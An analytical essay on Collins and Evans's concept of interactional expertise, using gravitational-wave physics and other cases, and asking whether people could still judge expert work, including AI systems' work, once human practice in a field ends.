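# Whether interactional expertise survives without a human community of contributory experts

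## Interactional expertise and its use in judging experts

Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a specialist field and judge matters within it as its practitioners do, without being able to do their work. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, introduced the term in 2002 and have since built a general theory of expertise around it. People acquire interactional expertise through years of conversation with practitioners. Sociologists who study scientists can have it, as can specialist journalists, managers of large technical projects and sports coaches who never played. If AI systems come to do a field's work better than any person, its community of human practitioners could shrink or disappear. It is an open question what would then happen to the interactional expertise that people learn from that community.

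### Collins among the physicists

The idea came partly from Collins's own fieldwork. For decades he studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time from distant cosmic events. He did so intensively for ten years from the mid-1990s, travelling to most of the field's conferences and emailing continually with people in it. Collins (2016) recalls in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that by the late 1990s he could hold fluent technical conversations with the physicists. He had never built their apparatus, done their calculations or helped to write their papers.

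Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reproduce part of a heated argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO's instruments are interferometers, which send laser light down long arms and compare the returning beams. Anything other than a gravitational wave that disturbs the mirrors or the light counts as noise and can hide a real signal. The project had a prototype with 40-metre arms and was going on to machines with 4-kilometre arms, at a cost of $100 million. Collins argued the case of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and told Barish that he did not yet understand the noise in the prototype well enough to build the large machines with confidence.

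Barish's answer seemed decisive. The prototype had already reached a sensitivity of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The new arms would be a hundred times longer, and the extra length alone would provide the hundredfold improvement needed to reach the design figure of 10⁻²¹. If so, no unknown source of noise could prevent that improvement, and there was nothing more to learn from the prototype.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which sends escaping light back into the instrument so that more of it circulates. Barish said no, and agreed that the large machines would need the additional light. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish said "Of course", but maintained that noise of that sort was "technical", a matter of hard and boring work, and that his claim was about fundamental noise. Collins replied that a previous director,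 Robbie Vogt, had found that unexpected noise appeared whenever the team changed the configuration. Barish said that this noise was technical too.

When Collins prepared the transcript for publication, he interrupted it just before his question about power recycling and asked readers to work out what he would say next. Anyone who had followed the physics up to that point could see why Barish's argument was persuasive. Collins wrote that a reader who could find no reply to it had less interactional expertise than he did, even if the explanation had seemed clear. He reserves the term for the ability to carry on the argument, as distinct from the ability to follow an explanation.

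Collins chose and annotated the episode himself, and he was arguing a physicist's case, so it serves better as an illustration than as a test. In his 2004 book *Gravity's Shadow*, he wrote that his performance gave him no say over the instrument. Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it, whereas no decision depended on what Collins thought. Collins and Evans call this a sociological reason for leaving decisions to the scientists. It concerns who is responsible for a decision, not how well Collins understood the noise.

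### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and Evans use the term "contributory expertise" for the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. A physicist who designs a mirror suspension or works out what signal a detector should pick up has it. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's spoken language to make sound practical judgements about the field. Contributory experts have this too, since in Collins's view nobody could learn the craft without it. A person like Collins, who has the language but none of the practical skills, is a "special interactional expert".

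Such a person learns a practice language, the specialist way of talking that develops around an activity such as tennis or gravitational-wave physics. Vocabulary is only a small part of it. Much of what practitioners know is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not stated explicitly and perhaps could not. Collins and Evans (2017), in *The Bearing of Studies of Expertise and Experience (SEE) on Ethnography*, hold that fluent speech carries this knowledge in its form, its substance and even its silences.

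Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection, announced in the early 1970s that he had detected the waves, but within a few years most of his colleagues had stopped believing him. In 1996 he published a paper linking those old signals to gamma-ray bursts, which were then unexplained. Collins, who had read the paper, asked a large sample of physicists about it and found that none of them had. An outsider who came across it in a library would have seen nothing to distinguish it from the papers around it, and could have learned that it did not count only through contact with the people who were ignoring it.

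Collins and Evans therefore insist on immersion, meaning long participation in a community's conversation, and deny that reading can replace it. In *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), Collins and his Cardiff colleague Martin Weinel wrote that the only way they knew to acquire tacit knowledge was through sustained social contact with the group that has it.

Special interactional experts are rare, but practising scientists rely on the same ability every day. Gravitational-wave physicists each master one or two narrow specialties and have to coordinate with many colleagues whose work they could not do, which they manage by talking. Peer reviewers have seldom practised exactly what they review. The committees that Collins watched at the US National Science Foundation made technical decisions by reporting results and arguing about them, without doing any experiments or calculations. Gary Sanders, a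 former project manager of LIGO, told Collins that he used interactional expertise to deal with the many kinds of work he directed.

The border between interactional and contributory expertise is blurred in places. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit in *Expertise revisited II* that they still cannot say where it lies in literary criticism, whose practice itself consists of language. They also find peer reviewers hard to classify, because reviewers rely mainly on interactional expertise but clearly contribute to a field. They consider these problems philosophically irritating but of little practical importance.

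### What one person can learn from language alone

The account rests on what Collins and Evans call the separation principle. They start from the view, taken from the philosopher Peter Winch and through him from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a group's practices and its concepts are inseparable. Winch's example was the surgeon, whose conduct in the operating theatre makes no sense without the idea of a germ. Collins and Evans accept that a community needs both a language and a practice, and could not have developed one without the other. But they hold that a single member can learn the language from the rest, and come to understand the practice through it, without ever taking part.

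Collins first published the argument in 1996, in a review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who held that computers could not act intelligently because they had no bodies. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins agreed that this would be true of a society of lions. Lions' knees do not bend as ours do, so their language would not include chairs in the way that ours does. But he argued that if people raised a single lion cub that was able to converse, it would learn to talk about chairs and recognise them despite its legs, because the people around it would have human bodies and interests. Collins therefore disagreed with Dreyfus about how much of a body an individual needs. He still thought that computers could not be intelligent, but his reason was that nobody could socialise them.

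Collins's later example is tennis. He suggests that someone blind from birth who has always used a wheelchair could come to understand the game by discussing it at length with players. "Understand" here refers only to what a person can show in conversation or in answering questions, and excludes physical skills such as serving, which nobody learns by talking. The example also depends on people playing tennis, since otherwise there would be no tennis language to learn. Collins and Evans go further and suggest that an individual's practice language would wither or become distorted without continual contact with the talk of people who practise, though they say this idea still needs testing.

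Collins and Evans have also proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no purely linguistic test would distinguish them from a contributory expert. They call this a "bold conjecture", a term from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to put forward daring claims and then try to refute them. In 2007 they did not really believe the hypothesis themselves, and they used imitation games to look for where it would fail. In these games, a judge questions a practitioner and someone who has only learned the talk, and tries to tell them apart. Collins and Evans have since conceded that the hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect the early development of the brain.

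Judging experts requires much less than the strong hypothesis claims for interactional expertise. A project manager has to understand the engineering well enough to choose sensibly between proposals, but does not have to be indistinguishable from an engineer in every conceivable conversation. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) still claims that interactional expertise provides enough understanding to make such choices. That more modest claim could be true even if the strong hypothesis turned out to be false in some hard cases.

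### Judging from outside and from inside

Meta-expertise is the ability to judge other people's expertise. Collins and Evans describe its varieties in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. The most important division is between judges who know something about the subject and those who know nothing about it.

A judge of the first kind assesses the expert from outside. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide for the Australian parliament, explains how politicians and officials can do this when they cannot follow a technical dispute. They can ask whether a speaker has the demeanour of a scientist, has a place among other scientists, and has money or political advantage at stake. They can also look at credentials, track record and experience, the three measurable signs that Collins and Evans list. These checks help them decide whom to believe but do not enable them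 to judge independently whether the claim is true.

People without technical expertise can judge technical claims very well. Most people know too little physics to check the footage of the Moon landings, but they know enough about how people behave to see that nobody could have kept so large a deception going. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England had learned from years of misleading statements about contamination to be wary of new ones. People from elsewhere lacked that experience.

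Credentials and track record can also mislead. Martin Fleischmann, one of the two chemists who announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an enviable record. He still believed in the effect after the scientific community had rejected it. A citizen who relied on credentials and track record would have sided with him, and would have judged less well than one who had merely noticed in the newspapers that other scientists had tried the idea and found that it did not work.

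Judging from inside means using knowledge of the subject, which can range from a general grasp of science to the fluency of a special interactional expert or a practitioner. Insiders also use social clues, and these are finer than the ones outsiders use. When gravitational-wave physicists weighed a colleague's result, they considered the colleague's honesty, previous failures, style of presentation and standing in various scientific networks. Collins and colleagues class this with specialist expertise because only someone socialised into the community can do it properly. Immersion therefore improves a person's judgement of both people and claims.

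Collins and Evans acknowledge that the details of their classification of meta-expertise need more work. A reviewer of their book in American Scientist objected more broadly that their conception of expertise makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant to a problem, but less sense when several specialties and their spokesmen compete. This objection is fair for public controversies, where people may first have to settle which field the problem belongs to. It has less force where everyone agrees what the work is and the difficulty is telling whether someone has done it well.

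### Judging downward and upward

Inside judgement is most dependable when the judge knows more than the person judged, which Collins and Evans call downward discrimination. Reuters Institute (2026), in a study of how journalists assess experts, describes it as the most reliable form of meta-expertise in their scheme, and the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) label inside judgement in general "down-directional". The judge need not know much. Collins and colleagues cite a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because developers had used radioactive markers to make them. A very modest knowledge of science is enough to see that this is wrong.

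Upward judgement is much less reliable. When an expert says something that sounds mistaken to someone who knows less, either the expert is wrong or the listener lacks the knowledge needed to see why the statement is right, and the listener can't tell which. In a downward judgement, the better-informed person can usually identify the error and explain where it came from.

People also misjudge their own expertise. Thomas and Buckmaster report Collins and Evans's view that reading misleads people in two ways. Popular books leave out the detail and the scientists' doubts, so the subject seems simpler than it is. Journal articles are so difficult that finishing one feels like mastery. Either kind of reader may believe they know more than the people in a dispute when they actually know less. The Reuters Institute study raises the same difficulty about downward discrimination in general, namely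 who decides which direction is down.

Thabo Mbeki's decision on HIV drugs is the gravest example in this literature. As president of South Africa in 1999, Mbeki defended his government's refusal to give pregnant women with HIV the drug AZT, which reduces the risk that a mother will pass the virus to her child. He pointed to a large scientific literature in which the drug was described as dangerous. Such papers existed, some by people with impressive qualifications, but specialists had reached a strong consensus that the drugs worked. Mbeki took the papers as proof that specialists still disagreed. Like someone reading Weber's 1996 paper in a library, he could not tell from the texts which ones experts no longer took seriously.

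Even substantial training may not put someone in a position to judge an expert from above. Kai Kupferschmidt, a science journalist with a degree in molecular biomedicine, told the Reuters Institute that five years of study did not equip him to evaluate a leading virologist that way. Instead, he interviews many virologists, asks each about the others' claims, and stops when he hears nothing new. In effect, he relies on the judgement of people at least as expert as the person he is assessing. Zvi Reich, a journalism scholar at Ben-Gurion University, was more pessimistic in the same study, holding that expertise can only be evaluated from the top down and that other strategies work arbitrarily.

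Taken strictly, Reich's rule would mean that nobody could judge the best people in a field. Interactional expertise offers a partial way out if "down" refers to understanding of the subject rather than skill in performing it. A manager who could never build an interferometer may still understand the choices involved as well as the engineers do, and can then judge their proposals as an equal. Collins's argument with Barish was roughly of this kind. Collins could not have improved the instrument, but he could find the place where Barish's reasoning depended on an untested configuration, and Barish had to answer him. How far this solves the problem depends on how closely a fluent outsider's understanding matches a practitioner's, which is an empirical question that a persuasive performance in one argument does not settle.

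People who supervise AI systems will need a solution of this sort more than anyone. Once a system does a piece of work better than every human, no supervisor can judge it from a position of greater skill or consult a human colleague who can. Supervisors can learn little from a machine's demeanour or credentials, though they can still record its successes and failures. To judge a new piece of its work from inside, they would have to understand the work well enough to notice a questionable step and ask about it, as Collins did with power recycling. According to Collins and Evans, people acquire that understanding by talking for years with those who do the work. If machines do the work best, it is uncertain whom supervisors could learn from and whether they could still judge the work from inside.

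## The argument that it lapses when human practice ends

Collins and Evans developed their theory for fields in which people do the work. If machines took over such a field, the theory suggests that interactional expertise would not last there. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument with AI in it. Its first two steps come from Collins and Evans, and the other two extend their theory to AI:

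1. People acquire interactional expertise only through immersion in the talk of practitioners.
2. Practice creates that talk and keeps it accurate.
3. Once AI systems outperform every human practitioner, people stop practising.
4. Interactional expertise therefore lapses.

"Practitioners" here means human practitioners. If people could learn as much from talking to an AI system about its work as Collins learned from talking to physicists, interactional expertise could survive the end of human practice.

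The argument requires only that immersion be necessary for understanding a field, not that it be sufficient, so it does not depend on the strong interactional hypothesis. Some critics hold that a person must do some of the work, not just talk about it, to really understand a practice. If they are right, the end of human practice would do even more damage, because people would lose the chance to do the work as well as to hear about it.

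### Why reading may not be enough

The main support for the first step is the case of Joseph Weber's 1996 paper linking his old signals to gamma-ray bursts, which none of the physicists Collins asked had read. A reader could not have learned from the paper itself that physicists were ignoring it. Collins and Evans use the case to set a minimum requirement for interactional expertise, which is having spent enough time in conversation with specialists to know which publications they take seriously. Some papers on any topic are not credible, and a reader has to recognise the credible ones before deciding what to do about the rest.

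Collins later asked physicists directly why they ignore papers of this kind. *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) compares the resources experts and non-experts have for judging maverick claims. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor disputing that the field's standard instruments, interferometers whose light travels through a vacuum, can detect gravitational waves. The paper looked professional, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists nevertheless recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

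Collins and Thorne (2026) list the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal's authors were a small group who cited one another. The paper's style also put the physicists off, in ways that were partly hard to state. Finally, the paper was a cranky attack on relativity, a familiar type that they considered outdated. Collins added his own reason, that scientific training had directed the physicists' attention towards some journals and assumptions and away from others.

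An outsider could check some of these points. Databases show what else a person has published, and a patient reader could count how often a journal's authors cite each other, although Collins and Thorne point out that it would be hard to say how much is too much. Other points are no use to an outsider. A physicist who has never heard of a journal in the field has reason to think it doesn't matter, because physicists hear about the journals that do, but someone outside physics can't draw that inference. Similarly, only people who follow a field's arguments know when one of them is over.

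The study has weaknesses as evidence for the first step. The group was small, and Collins drew up the list of reasons partly from his own knowledge of the field. The physicists could dismiss the paper quickly, and much of what they relied on was not in it, but this does not prove that a determined reader would have reached a different verdict.

Collins and Thorne also explain why a reader would be at a disadvantage. In their account, a new claim becomes established science through argument within a group of experts, and the crucial part of that argument is spoken. They count emails and text messages as conversation once people have got to know one another face to face. As the field matures, its members write down some, but never all, of what they know. Scientists hardly ever cite most of the resulting papers, and probably few people read them. Someone who relies on the literature therefore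 gets a late record of the argument, with the important papers mixed in among the rest. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, likewise say that scientists learn what not to read through long face-to-face contact with other experts.

Some of their results nevertheless suggest that a system can learn more from text than the first step allows. They asked ChatGPT 5.1 about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that physicists can measure but cannot yet derive from theory. Several questions concerned derivations from fringe papers, which ChatGPT did not endorse. Two physicists scored its five answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. On these points ChatGPT largely agreed with people who had attended conferences, although it had never attended one itself. Collins and colleagues explain that mainstream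 science dominates the internet, so a system that follows the statistics of text will usually repeat the mainstream view.

Language models did worse on a question from outside the usual discussion. Collins invented a report that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked a panel of models to write it up for a physics journal. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected so heavy a black hole, because the waves' frequency would have been too low. Models improve quickly, so this failure is weak evidence about the limits of text. Together, the two results fit a narrower version of the first step, in which reading can teach the settled view of a field but people need practitioners' talk to judge new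 or unusual work. The narrower version is enough for the argument, because the supervisors of a superior AI system would have to judge new work.

### How practice sustains a language

The second step is the claim that a practice language depends on practitioners' talk and withers or becomes distorted without it. Collins and Evans call interactional expertise on its own "parasitical" for this reason, though they admit that the idea still needs testing.

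Collins explains the relation between talk and practice with a diagram of a specialist field, in which several figures each strike an anvil with a hammer. The hammers and anvils stand for the specialists' different practical skills, and wavy lines between the figures stand for the language they share. A smiling figure with no hammer or anvil represents the special interactional expert.

Each specialist does only one or two kinds of work, so someone who has learned the field's language but none of its practical skills may differ from any one specialist by only a single skill. Collins (2011), in *Language and practice*, holds that individuals usually get most of their practical understanding from the language. But the language exists only because people do the practical work. Collins argues that a group of people who only talked could never have developed it, because there would have been no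 practice for the language to contain.

The diagram gives a good reason to think that a practice language cannot begin without practice. The argument that the expertise lapses also requires a separate claim, that the language decays after practice stops. A community that already had the language could go on speaking and teaching it after the last specialist stopped practising. Collins and Evans say that societies have to keep using and refreshing both language and practice, but not how quickly a language would decline if the practice stopped.

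Interactional expertise could decay through forgetting. In Collins's argument with Barry Barish, much depended on whether noise changed with the configuration of the instrument. People who never ran an instrument would rarely need to mention this distinction and might eventually stop making it. The talk could also stay fluent but become wrong. People who do a job keep discovering that things they have said about it are false, as LIGO's scientists did when they changed the configuration and unexpected noise appeared. People who only talked would make no such discoveries. Their errors would be hard to notice because they would still sound, and probably feel, like experts.

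Collins discusses a case that resembles this distortion. Soldiers seem reluctant to describe the horrors of the front line to people who have not been there. Much of the language of war that civilians hear is jingoistic instead, and it misleads young people into volunteering. Unlike in the argument's case, the fighting continues and the people who know about it are keeping quiet. But the case shows how other talk can replace practitioners' talk, and how people may then believe they understand a practice when they do not.

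The dependence claim would be hard to test directly, because an imitation game needs a practitioner for the other player to imitate. Collins and Evans suggest further checks on people who claim interactional expertise, such as how long they have spent talking with the field's core group of scientists and whether they know without explanation which publications are credible. These checks also assume that a community of experts exists. Once the last practitioners had died, researchers could find out whether the remaining speakers agreed with one another, but not whether a practitioner would have agreed with them. They would need some other standard, such as whether the speakers' predictions came true.

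### Goddiksen's objection

In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen (2014) considers the distinction between the two kinds of expertise a fruitful starting point, but finds inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in Collins and Evans's account of it. Goddiksen also challenges the claim that a practice language is parasitical on practice.

Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, describe and then reply to Goddiksen's objection, which is based on how students become scientists. Research scientists teach the basic courses, but students often have more contact with teaching assistants, who are more likely to be advanced interactional experts than contributory ones. As students specialise, they pick up parts of the languages of neighbouring fields, and they learn the tricks of the trade through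 exercises. Goddiksen concludes that people sometimes gain interactional expertise without much contact with contributory experts, and sees "no principled reason" why someone could not gain a basic form of it from primary sources alone, which in science means research papers.

If this is right, someone who speaks a field's language without practising in the field can pass that language on to another person, and a reader may be able to learn some of it from texts. People could then still learn the language after practice ended, at least for a while.

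Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accept part of the objection. They rely on Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three types. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but has not, such as the critical step in a textbook problem. A student can learn the step from a classmate or a teaching assistant, or by persisting with the problem. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, and in principle a person could acquire it alone after seeing enough skilled performances. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it only through immersion in the group.

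Collective tacit knowledge enables a scientist to see which papers are out of date and which questions are worth asking. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte cite Collins's claim that he would be more likely than a partly trained graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, though perhaps not its solution. They add that technically competent outsiders who try to contribute to a field without this knowledge risk being seen as cranks, particularly in physics.

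Collins and Evans reply that teaching assistants have expertise in classroom science, which differs from science at the research front. A student who has learned the classroom language has not yet learned the one researchers use.

The dispute is partly about how to define interactional expertise. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte treat immersion as an essential part of the definition. On that definition, nobody could acquire the expertise from books, however much the books taught, and the first step of the argument would be true by definition. The factual question is whether people who learn from teaching assistants or texts can judge a field as well as people who learn from practitioners. Thabo Mbeki's misreading of the literature on AZT suggests that texts can mislead readers, but he was not a scientist, so his mistake is weak evidence about Goddiksen's students.

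Goddiksen's examples also come from fields in which research continues. A teaching assistant in a physics department works near people who do physics, and what the assistant teaches comes from them. The examples therefore suggest that someone can learn a field's language while one or two steps removed from its practice. They do not show how long the language would stay accurate if every teacher had learned it from someone who had never practiced in the field either.

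### Whether people would stop practising

People would not necessarily stop practising a skill just because AI systems outperformed them. Most people who practise a skill are already worse at it than somebody else. Physicists stay in physics after meeting better physicists, and amateurs play tennis knowing that they will never win Wimbledon. The argument therefore needs a further premise about why people practise. If they do it only because an employer will pay for the best result available, a better and cheaper machine could end the practice. They might carry on if they enjoyed the work, the law required a human to be responsible for it, or the machines were too expensive to use for everything. Whether people keep practising after machines overtake them is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

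It also matters which parts of the work people keep. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe Duarte's research on palaeoclimatology, the study of past climates. Laboratory technicians in that field can wash sediment cores and prepare samples for analysis without understanding the theory. The scientists who interpret the data need the field's language. They have to know how the laboratory produced the data, the history of the Earth system and what makes it change. Only contributions that require the language earn authorship of a paper.

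If AI systems took over the interpretation and left people to wash the cores, human practice in palaeoclimatology would continue but would do little to keep the field's language current. The language might lose very little if machines washed the cores and people kept doing the interpretation. Counting the people still employed in the field would not distinguish between these outcomes.

Supervising AI systems might itself count as a practice. Collins does not settle whether the technical manager of a large scientific project, who does none of the physical work but decides how others should proceed with it, is engaged in a practice. People who directed AI systems would be in a similar position, and would probably develop their own practice language, with terms for how the systems fail and when to trust them. That language could be useful without preserving the language of the underlying field.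 Unlike LIGO's managers, who talked to people who built mirrors and looked for sources of noise, supervisors of an AI physicist might talk mainly to other supervisors.

Human practice may end earlier in some sciences than in others. Collins and Thorne describe "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so thoroughly on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. This work is limited more by time and money than by creativity, and Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not contribute to it. Current conversation also matters less in these sciences, because researchers have learned the common procedures by the time they finish a PhD. If people left such a field, those already trained in it might remain good judges for some time, as long as the machines kept to the procedures these people knew.

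### What could lapse, and when

The claim that interactional expertise lapses could mean that the people who have it lose it, that newcomers can no longer acquire it, or that it no longer matches the most advanced work in the field. These changes could happen many years apart, and not all of them depend on the end of human practice.

People who already have the expertise would probably keep much of it for a while. According to Collins and colleagues, Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and has twice passed imitation games as one of them. He would still be able to talk about interferometers a week after the last human physicist stopped work. The dependence claim implies that his fluency would eventually fade, but nobody knows whether that would take two years or twenty. Former practitioners could still talk to one another and would remember doing the work.

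Newcomers would have more trouble, because they need a community that still talks about the practice and will let them listen. Collins gives cults, criminal gangs and the very rich as examples of groups that may refuse outsiders this opportunity. A field whose last human experts all worked under strict commercial secrecy could be almost as hard to enter. If former practitioners were willing to teach, newcomers could learn from them until the last one died. Later learners would depend on teachers who had never practised, and whether they could acquire the expertise depends on whether Goddiksen or Collins and Evans are right. In this sense, the expertise might take a generation or more to lapse.

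A person's expertise can also become outdated while they can still talk about the field. Collins and Evans say that some people with interactional expertise should have no part in a technical decision because their contributory expertise is outdated. Their examples are Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, who influenced Mbeki's decision on HIV drugs. Collins and Evans describe both as Nobel laureates, but only Mullis was one; Duesberg was a prominent molecular biologist. The two scientists' achievements and fluency in biology made them more persuasive to a politician than a layperson would have been. Both men disagreed with the specialists on substance, rejecting the conclusion that HIV causes AIDS, so outdated knowledge may not fully explain their error.

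In that case there were up-to-date specialists who could contradict them. If AI systems did the most advanced work in a field, all its human experts could fall behind together, with no better-informed human colleague to point it out.

This could happen without anyone giving up the practice. Physicists might go on designing detectors and arguing about them at conferences while AI systems designed better ones on different principles. Newcomers could still learn the physicists' language as Collins did, but it would reflect the detectors that people built. Someone who had mastered it might miss the questionable step in an AI system's design, because physicists had never had reason to discuss a step of that kind.

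How much this would matter depends on how far the machines' methods departed from human ones. If a system used familiar methods faster and with fewer mistakes, physicists could still follow its reasoning and ask sensible questions about it. If its methods were new, physicists could no longer keep their judgement up to date by talking only to one another, and would have to learn about the methods from the systems that used them.

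## The view that AI systems could become the community to learn from

According to Collins and Evans, a practice language needs "the talk of those who engage in the practices it encapsulates" to survive. A machine that does a field's work and can talk about it seems to fit that description. The argument that interactional expertise would lapse assumes that only people can supply this talk, but the dependence claim does not require that.

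When Collins and Evans published those words in 2015, no machine could both do expert work and discuss it. AI systems now write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. They also answer questions in ordinary language for as long as someone keeps asking. The physicists Collins learned from had their own work to do and could have refused to talk to him. Someone learning from an AI system would have an expert to themselves and could repeat an elementary question without embarrassment. If people acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with whoever does the work, machines might offer that conversation to far more people than any human community has.

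### An old language or a new one

AI systems could take over from human practitioners in two ways. They could preserve the practice language that people have developed and teach it to newcomers. A system trained on a field's papers, lectures and recorded conversations might go on using the language of today's gravitational-wave physicists long after the last of them had retired. Or a new practice language could grow out of the AI systems' own work, and people could learn it from the systems as Collins learned the physicists' language from physicists.

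These proposals would prevent different kinds of lapse. An AI teacher of the old language would let newcomers acquire it and former practitioners stay fluent by talking to the system, but the language would still fall behind the most advanced work. Learning a new language from the systems that do that work would keep people's expertise up to date. Newcomers could learn this language, though it would not be what human practitioners knew, and people fluent in the old one would have to start again.

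A system that only talked about the old practice might retain everything it had learned, because a trained model stays the same until its developers change it. But as with a group of people who only talked, talk alone would never reveal that something practitioners used to say was false. This would matter to a supervisor who had to judge a detector designed on different principles, though it might not matter to someone who wanted to know how people once built interferometers.

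AI systems could keep the old language alive, in Collins and Evans's sense, if they kept doing the work as people had done it. If they used new methods, they would no longer engage in the practices that the old language encapsulates, so their talk could sustain only a new language.

People and AI systems might also develop a shared language. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017), which classifies the ways communities with different languages cooperate, distinguishes learning another group's practice language from building an inter-language, in which the two sides move towards a merger. An inter-language might be enough for a supervisor to instruct an AI system and understand its reports. It would probably be less useful for finding a questionable step in the system's work, because it would contain only what the two sides had already needed to discuss.

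### Lions, heptapods and machines

People could learn a new language from machines only if they could understand what the machines did. Collins has used thought experiments to ask how different two kinds of creature can be before immersion stops working. In 1996 he argued that a lion cub able to converse would learn to talk about chairs if it grew up among people. In 2020 he called this example fanciful. He still held that an unusual body need not prevent an individual from learning a language, but he now explained why no lion can talk. Human brains and speech evolved together, along with other human features such as walking upright and opposable thumbs.

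Many cats and dogs grow up in human families, where Collins considers the conditions for learning language as good as a baby's, but none has come close to holding a conversation. Researchers have also raised chimpanzees and tried to teach them to speak or sign, with very limited success. Collins concluded that immersion works only if the learner's brain is not too different from the brains of those who developed the language.

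Collins then imagined a person learning from heptapods, the aliens in the film *Arrival*. They speak a language he calls Cloud, and no human language can translate their science exactly. Collins already shared English with the physicists he studied, but a visitor to the heptapods would have to learn their everyday language as well as any specialist one, more like an anthropologist in a remote society.

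If Cloud merely used sounds outside the range of human hearing, a device that converted the frequencies would solve the problem. But if the heptapods communicated in a way that human brains had no structure to decode, no amount of immersion would help. The heptapods' brains might also have so much more capacity than ours that we could never grasp their world. Even then, they might not understand us, just as people have more powerful brains than dogs but probably cannot comprehend a world in which smell is so important.

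Collins is much more optimistic about human groups. He thinks human brains are all similar enough that some members of any group could learn any other group's language, given the ability and the opportunity. Individuals can still fail, as Collins did when he tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by immersion.

An AI system that taught the old human language would pose no problem of this kind for its students, since people developed that language and have always been able to learn it. It is less certain that the machine could learn it properly. In 2020 Collins thought that a machine might need something like a human brain to become fluent through immersion, and said it was an open question whether anyone could build one. Language models have since become fluent, although they are much less like a human brain than a chimpanzee's brain is. Their success suggests that fluent talk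 does not require a similar brain, but it does not settle whether the models understand what they are talking about. Collins and Thorne, who call the models "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies", choose not to explore that question.

If AI systems developed a new language, people might be in the position of the visitor to the heptapods. An AI system's arguments might be too long for anyone to hold in mind, or might depend on distinctions for which people had no concepts. But AI systems start out much closer to us than heptapods do. Language models are trained on human writing, so their work in a field would probably begin with human ideas and move away from them. People who followed the changes from the beginning might keep up, while someone who arrived twenty years later might find the language almost impossible to learn.

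Collins also distinguishes understanding a language from translating it. A person can be fluent in two languages even if some things said in one have no exact equivalent in the other. An AI system that reported unfamiliar work in plain English would be translating, and the translation might leave out what a supervisor most needed to know. To learn the language itself, the supervisor would have to learn the distinctions on which the work depended. The system's statements about its work would also have to be accurate, and researchers have begun to test whether such statements are.

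### Whether there is a conversation to join

Collins names two barriers that can stop even a capable learner. There may be no practice language to learn, as with soldiers' experience of the front line, or there may be one that outsiders cannot access. Both barriers could arise with AI systems.

Human specialists need a common language partly because they cannot do one another's jobs. A single AI system that did all the work might not need one. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how a machine can learn to beat anyone at chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself and noting which moves lead to victory. But nobody can become fluent in the language of chess by talking to such a machine.

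A practice language seems more likely to develop if many AI agents divide up a task and write to one another about it. It could also develop if people kept questioning the systems and the answers affected what the systems did next. People would then help create the language they were learning.

AI systems might also be a poor substitute for a community because they agree with one another too much. Physicists differ in training and temperament, and an outsider learns a lot from hearing them argue. Copies of one model have the same training, so a learner who consulted ten of them might hear roughly the same opinion ten times. Systems from different developers would probably disagree more, though perhaps not much more if their training text was similar.

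The people who controlled the AI systems would decide who could learn from them. Scientists who build gravitational-wave detectors continually display their mechanisms for others to inspect. Collins contrasts them with Silicon Valley companies, which need to make a profit and keep their mechanisms secret. A company could let outsiders question an AI system about its results but refuse to discuss how the system reached them, or it could keep its most capable system for internal use.

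Collins also thinks access depends on what a group has to gain from admitting outsiders. He cites W. E. B. Du Bois's account of black servants in the United States, who had to understand their white employers' world as well as their own. The employers paid them to spend their working lives in that world, and had no comparable need to understand the servants' world. A company that needed regulators' approval might similarly have a reason to help them understand its AI systems. Without such a reason, it might see informed outsiders as only a nuisance.

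### What language models lack, according to Collins

Collins's main objection to language models is that they miss the early part of human socialisation, the process by which people become members of a society. He divides socialisation into three stages. Children learn to speak and acquire basic moral concepts at home. At school they learn to write and begin technical subjects, and in higher education or an apprenticeship they learn specialist languages and skills. A language model is, in Collins's phrase, "born into a body of text", so it starts with writing, partway through the school stage.

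He speculates that children get their first idea of truth at home. A parent who always calls a rattle a rattle teaches the child that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are right. Research scientists also establish new facts in small groups whose members trust one another. Families and research groups both shut out most outside opinions, whereas the internet includes them all. A model trained on the internet learns to write fluently because nearly everyone who writes there is fluent, but the text doesn't reliably show which of their claims are true.

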